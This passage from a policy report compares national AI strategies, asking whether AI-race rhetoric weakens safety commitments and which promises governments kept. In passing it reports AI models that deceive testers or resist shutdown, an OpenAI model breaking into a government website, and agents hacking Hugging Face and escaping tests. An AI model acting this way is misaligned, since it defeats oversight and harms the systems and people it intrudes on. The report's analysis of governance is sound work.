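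Promises in a strategy are also easy to make. A government determined to win the AI race could fill its plan with meetings and research programmes, then avoid any law that slowed its companies down. Abiri's argument is mostly about law, and it fits the United States fairly well. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate rejected the ban. In the action plan, as AGORA reproduces it, the White House wrote that companies had to be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" for the country to keep its global lead.

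Khlaaf and Myers West would probably object to the testing column as well. They argue that tests of a model's general abilities can't show that it is safe for a particular job. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against stated requirements, and have no general test for vehicles. This is a strong objection to using a chatbot's test scores to approve a weapons system. It is weaker for catastrophic misuse, because someone trying to make a pathogen won't keep to the developer's intended use, so a general test of what the model can do is quite useful.

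### Which dangers governments name

Race language seems more likely to affect which dangers a government addresses than how many commitments it makes. A government that sees AI as a race may pay most attention to dangers that a rival could exploit, such as cyberattacks, weapons and foreign models, and less to the danger of its own companies losing control of a system.

| Danger | Governments that name it in the strategies compared above |
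|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | United States, Japan, Canada |
| Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | United States, Japan; Australia in part, for biology |
| Rivals' AI models | United States |
| Loss of control | India; Japan in part, for chains of malfunctions |

The United States best fits the claim that race language goes with weaker safety provisions. The White House wanted tests of adversaries' models for hidden malicious behaviour, research into whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Its plan has no comparable passage on an American system escaping its operators' control. India's guidelines contain no race language and list loss of control as a risk.

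The other countries offer less support for the claim. The Commission described AI as a race but named none of these dangers in its two strategies. Japan's government named both cyberattacks and weapons, but its language was about catching up in the use of AI. Only one country clearly fits the claim, and it has the most capable models, so its officials had good reason to worry about cyberattacks and weapons anyway.

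The July 2026 commentary from GCSP argues the opposite, that competing powers increasingly agree on the worst dangers. It lists four: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that behave in ways their operators can't predict or control. It describes the last as the most debated. Its evidence comes mostly from laws, bills and technical frameworks, where officials can go into more detail than in a plan for the whole economy.

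China shows how much the risks a government describes depend on the type of document. Its standards committee described models that deceive testers or resist shutdown, but the State Council mentioned neither danger in its "AI Plus" opinions. Both bodies serve the same leadership and have the same rivals, so race framing can't easily explain the difference.

### Changes within one country

Comparing one country at two dates gives better evidence than comparing different countries, because wealth, legal systems and AI industries vary less within a country over time than between countries. The United States is the most useful case. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence might gain lasting dominance. The administration restricted China's access to advanced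 chips in October 2022, and a year later it required American developers to report their largest training runs. It therefore saw AI as a race while imposing the strictest federal oversight of compute the country has had.

President Trump kept the idea of a race and removed the reporting duty. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued that R1 proved the President right because the old order had "hamstrung" American companies. The timing suggests that R1 was a later justification for the decision, not the reason for it.

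The meaning of winning had also changed. Biden's advisers wanted to build the most powerful AI before China did, which was a reason to deny China chips. Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips more widely. No one could have predicted which of these policies to expect from race language alone.

The list of dangers changed between the two administrations roughly as the narrower claim predicts. Biden's order named evasion of human control as a danger, while the 2025 plan has no equivalent and gives more space to adversaries' models. But the commitments also got weaker. The strongest one's rating fell from 4 to 3, and a duty on American companies disappeared, so the United States doesn't show that race framing affects the choice of dangers more than it affects the commitments.

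The clearest example of the suspected mechanism, in which concern about the race weakens safety measures, came in May 2026, when President Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models. He said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports that the abandoned version would have had the government vet models for national security risks. The weaker order he signed twelve days later provided only for voluntary access, for a shorter period than in an earlier draft.

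Even so, the race may have been the argument and not the cause. The same commentary suspects that pressure from Silicon Valley stopped the first signing. Transformer describes a similar campaign in 2024 against a Californian bill on safety testing, when a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies that dislike a rule for commercial reasons have every incentive to present it as a gift to China. (Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent of his earlier work with Cave.)

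China's plans, by contrast, added safety language as the government's ambitions grew, but that language scored nothing on the commitment test. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 referred only briefly to AI safety technology, according to AI Safety in China. Its successor covers safety in several sections, and in 2026 the premier's annual work report mentioned AI governance for the first time. A researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech recalled that Chinese policymakers used to worry about being too far behind the United States, and many observers found the new plan more confident.

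Japan's first and second plans have much the same framing. The second names more dangers, but the firmest promise on testing fell from 3 to 2. This matches the pattern in the narrower claim, but officials' alarm about new models explains the change better than race language does.

Britain's best safety score fell from a possible 3 in the 2021 strategy to 1 in the 2025 plan, and ministers then replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. A new concern with competition can't explain much of this change, because the 2021 strategy already aimed to make Britain an AI superpower.

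The EU and Australia fit the suspected link between race language and weaker safety provisions least well. The Commission adopted race language in 2025 but still began enforcing frontier developers' duties on schedule. The Australian government dropped its proposed guardrails with little talk of a race, then promised mandatory rules after an OpenAI model had broken into a government website. A desire for growth was apparently enough to weaken Australia's rules, and the accident did more to bring them back than any change in language.

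Race language could also weaken safety efforts abroad. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Essays in a Bennett School collection (2026) also challenge the idea that AI is a contest only one side can win. One participant's remark is weak evidence. But if American race language does weaken the position of safety advocates in China, the effect would appear in China's policies, and comparing each government's language with its own promises would not detect it.

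## Which commitments were carried out

Governments have kept about half of the main safety promises whose outcome outsiders can judge. The table sorts 30 promises and duties by type. They come from strategies and from the laws, orders and manifestos that carried out, replaced or contradicted those strategies. "Kept" means the government did what it said it would do, even if the result was weak. Singapore is not in the table because the main actions in its strategy include no definite promise of these types.

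| Type of promise | Kept | Unfinished, or no public result | Dropped | Too early to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found, fund or expand an institute | UK; Australia | Japan; India | none | Canada |
| Run evaluations | US: rivals' models; US: cyber benchmark | US: American models; China | none | Japan |
| Issue guidance or standards | EU; China; US: DNA screening, 2023 | US: DNA screening, 2025; US: secure data centres; UK: frontier regulation | none | UK: AI agent incidents |
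| Pass or apply a law | EU; South Korea; China | UK | Canada; Australia, 2024 | Australia, 2026 |
| Oversee compute | EU; South Korea | US: chipmaking components | US: training reports; US: AI exports | UK: verification |

Of the 25 promises old enough to judge, governments kept 12, dropped four, and either left the other nine unfinished or published nothing to show they had finished. Some of these classifications are debatable. China's 2017 goal of being able to assess AI safety counts as unfinished because the country's compulsory tests don't have to cover weapons or loss of control. The EU and South Korea each appear under both "laws" and "compute" because their laws contain safety duties and a training-compute threshold. The table leaves out promises whose outcome nobody has reported, such as the American emergency playbooks.

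No government abandoned a promise to set up or expand an institute, but institutes generally received funding faster than they added staff. Japan's institute got a much larger budget, yet its headcount barely changed in the months after the government promised to double it. The British and South Korean institutes reported evaluating the most models, 30 and 42 respectively, although neither government's plan had set a target. The American centre published results for Chinese models but not for the American models it was also meant to test under the plan.

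Governments have not finished three of the six older pieces of guidance they promised, although guidance should be the easiest kind of promise to keep. The unfinished three are harder to produce than they seem. An enforceable rule on DNA screening would make laboratories change how they buy DNA, a security standard for data centres has to withstand the best state hackers, and British ministers had to decide whether to legislate before they could explain how they would regulate frontier models. The finished documents are less demanding. The EU's code and China's emergency guidelines are voluntary, and the American screening framework of 2024, which followed from the 2023 order, accepts suppliers' own statements that they comply.

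The four dropped items were Canada's AI bill, Australia's proposed guardrails, the American duty to report large training runs, and a Biden-era framework for exporting AI technology. All four would have placed duties on companies. CNAS describes President Trump's decision to rescind the export framework as part of a shift from restricting such exports to promoting them. The EU, South Korea and China each kept a promise to legislate. Of the ten governments, only the EU has put binding duties on catastrophic risk into force and started using its powers to enforce them. South Korea is not yet enforcing its safety duties, and China's rules mostly control content.

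### How a delivery count can mislead

Governments prefer to report a single percentage. Suppose two governments, Northland and Southland, each publish a plan with 100 actions, 20 of which concern catastrophic risk.

| Actions completed | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on data centres and skills | 50 | 25 |
| 30 on AI in public services | 30 | 15 |
| 20 on catastrophic risk | 0 | 20 |
| **Total out of 100** | **80** | **60** |

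In a hypothetical example, Northland and Southland each plan 100 actions, 20 of them on safety. Northland completes every action except the 20 on safety, so it can announce that it has delivered 80% of its plan. Southland completes all 20 safety actions and 40 others, which gives it only 60%. If each safety action counted four times as much as any other, Northland would score 80 out of 160, or 50%, and Southland 120 out of 160, or 75%. Nobody can say that four is the right weight, but a plain count also gives safety actions a weight of one.

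The British government completed 38 of its 50 actions, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that stronger AI legislation was never among the 50. Ministers could therefore have completed them all without keeping their party's manifesto promise on frontier models. Lewis Silkin also found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. In the United States, GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* (2026) lists six programmes among the most significant to follow the American plan in its first year, including a chatbot platform with more than 1.5 million military users. None of the six deals with dangerous abilities in frontier models.

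Governments also tend to rate their own progress generously. After President Biden's White House reported on the first 90 days of its 2023 order, researchers at Stanford HAI checked 21 requirements that were due by then and that officials had described as complete. They confirmed 11 as fully implemented and found eight still in progress. In their public tracker, the researchers counted a requirement as implemented only if there was evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheet. After 180 days they could confirm 49 of 69, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. Some of the remaining work may have been finished without public evidence, but officials clearly reported more completed work than the available evidence supported.

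"Met" can also mean only that a project has started. In January 2026 City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) reported that only one of the four AI Growth Zones announced in Britain by then had begun preparing the ground. Later that month the UK government acknowledged that it still had to bring the zones "from designation to delivery". The industry association techUK, in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), welcomed the progress but noted that many of the actions closest to real-world impact were unfinished. Li's *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* (2026) argued that dashboards record money allocated, programmes launched and reports published, but not whether the economy has changed. The same objection applies to counts of tested models.

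Secrecy can make an outside count of completed work too low as well as too high. Agencies may have carried out some of the 33 American recommendations that the Wilson Center could not verify, but kept the work classified. An outside count would miss a secret test that stopped a dangerous release, even if that test was the plan's most valuable result.

### What the Stanford study and official audits found

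*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) gives a fuller account of the 2022 Stanford study of how well American agencies had carried out AI instructions that were already law. The researchers listed every separate instruction, such as an order that an agency "shall publish" something, in two executive orders from President Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They found 45. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each one, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when an instruction was vague.

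| Law or order | Implemented | Not implemented | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| AI in Government Act, 2020 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| **All 45 requirements** | **27%** | **16%** | **58%** |

The act of Congress had by far the largest share of confirmed failures, which is surprising because a statute is harder to cancel than an order. Many requirements remain unconfirmed, so the true share of finished work could be well above 27%. But many of these requirements were meant to inform the public, so an agency that did the work and told nobody fulfilled only part of their purpose.

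Some of the finished work also had little substance. Only five of 41 agencies had published the required plan on their regulatory powers over AI. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department had identified 11 relevant statutes, yet the two would count equally in a simple tally. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies known to use AI, 23 had published no list of their uses. The border agency appeared in its department's list, but the list omitted the facial recognition system that the agency described on its own website.

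Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of technical staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague orders that did not, for instance, make clear which agencies had to comply. They also consider whether agencies put less effort into an order signed in a president's last weeks because they doubt it will last. After they released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published a list of uses or an explanation. The researchers don't claim credit, but outside scrutiny may have helped.

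These requirements were mostly internal administrative tasks, so the 27% figure does not predict whether governments will keep promises about frontier models. Still, it is discouraging that agencies struggled to produce lists and plans that the law required.

Official audits show mixed results. GAO, Congress's auditor, selected 13 management and staffing requirements from the 2023 order and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. But in a broader review, GAO told twelve agencies to fully implement AI requirements already in federal law, policy and guidance. Agencies may struggle partly because there are so many requirements. FedScoop reported that GAO had counted 94 federal requirements on AI and ten bodies with a role in overseeing the government's work. In 2026 GAO also recommended that four departments and agencies, including defence and homeland security, change their policies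 so that officials systematically collect lessons from buying AI.

*Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* (2024), from Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found similar weaknesses in a draft strategy for AI in public services. The draft did not yet set out who owned it, how the government would fund it, or how to measure its performance. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later made recommendations on AI in government. In May 2026 the science department postponed its dates for five of them, citing limited resources and a reorganisation, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Some dates moved from January to autumn 2026, by which time the new prime minister had abolished the department.

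The European Court of Auditors found the EU's targets for AI investment vague and outdated (heise online, *EU Court of Auditors*). In a May 2024 report, the auditors also criticised poor coordination and weak monitoring of EU-funded projects (Agence Europe, *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*). The Commission's 2025 plans had many more dates and amounts, so the criticism may have had some effect.

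The British and European audits cover government use of AI or government investment in it, and none of the American audits checked a promise to test frontier models. Official auditors could check whether safety promises were carried out, as Lawrence and colleagues did for the earlier orders. Unlike academics, auditors can often ask to see unpublished files.

### Definite wording

One explanation for these differences is that governments are more likely to keep promises they have clearly defined. If so, promises that score higher on the commitment test should be kept more often, as should promises with dates.

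Of the 25 promises old enough to judge, 19 have a score on the test. Governments kept five of the eight that scored 3 or more, and four of the eleven that scored 2 or less. The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak, because a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about a quarter of the time if wording made no difference. The high-scoring group also includes the EU's notification duty and South Korea's decree. Both were already legal texts when scored, and the legal force that earned them points also helped to put them into practice. Without those two, governments kept three of the six high-scoring promises.

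DNA screening is the best evidence for this explanation. The American promise of 2023 named offices and deadlines and led to a framework, while the vaguer promise of 2025 had produced no public rule after a year. Australia named a body, a date and a budget for its institute, then founded it roughly on schedule. British ministers promised only to "seek to establish" frontier legislation, and two years later they still had no frontier bill.

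There are clear exceptions. Japan's promise to double its institute's staff named the body, the action and the time, but the government missed it because it could not hire quickly enough. The EU set a date and a budget for its computing gigafactories, but they were still "coming soon" months after the call for them was due to open. Britain did expand its institute, although the recommendation to "support and grow" it scored only 1.

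The Stanford evidence is mixed too. Lawrence and colleagues found that agencies were more likely to implement a requirement in the two executive orders if it had a deadline for a specific output. But agencies missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act. They also finished some work very late, including guidance on regulating AI issued about 16 months after it was due.

The 2023 order was implemented better, and according to Stanford HAI it defined tasks, responsibilities and timelines much more clearly than its predecessors. That supports the explanation, but the White House also led and reported on the work more actively. The 52% and 71% that Stanford confirmed can't be compared directly with the earlier 27%, because they cover only early tasks that officials had already said were finished.

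Clear wording probably helps most when the same government stays in office and has the staff to do the work. It gives little protection against a change of policy. The US requirement to report large training runs scored 4, but a new president cancelled it on his first day in office.

### Incidents and alarms

The other explanation is that governments act when something frightens them, whatever their strategies said. If so, action should follow incidents, the countries affected should do the most, and new measures should address the danger people have just seen before other dangers.

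Much of what happened in the US in 2026 followed a scare. After Anthropic warned about its own model, the administration imposed an export control that its plan had not mentioned. The administration's June order covered tests for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons, although the plan had covered both. There had been no comparable biological scare, and the promised screening rule had still not appeared. The companies' September agreement with President Trump included a promise about unintended hacking, two months after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

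Other governments reacted similarly. Japan rewrote a plan about six months old after officials became concerned about models such as Claude Mythos. Australia had dropped its guardrails in 2025. Within about two months of learning that an OpenAI model had broken into a government website, it promised a frontier regulator. In Britain, the Cabinet Office announced in October that it would work on AI agents and near misses. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee there cited agents that had broken out of tests and entered government systems as one reason the public might not trust AI.

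The EU and South Korea had passed their laws by the end of 2024, and the date on which the European Commission gained its enforcement powers was set long before the summer's incidents, so those incidents don't explain either. Alarm also doesn't reliably predict how far a government will go. Britain had at least as much reason to worry as Australia, but its ministers did not promise a frontier regulator. Lewis Silkin suspects a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation discourages other governments from legislating. That would fit ministers' fear of losing access to new models, but it doesn't explain Australia's position.

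The two explanations are more convincing together. Incidents in 2026 quickly led to promises, but governments could compel companies quickly only where they already had the legal power to do so. The European Commission sent formal requests for information about three weeks after its powers began. The American export control also relied on existing law. Australia, which had no such power over frontier developers, was still preparing legislation five months after the breach.

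Britain may be seeking a legal right to examine AI models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause in its cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The article is a commentary, and the clause is not law. A month later, the business committee still listed the lack of a legal right to see models among the ten gaps it identified, presumably because Parliament had not passed the bill. The clause would go well beyond the voluntary access that ministers described that autumn, and it would let officials require companies to answer questions after the next incident rather than rely on their cooperation.
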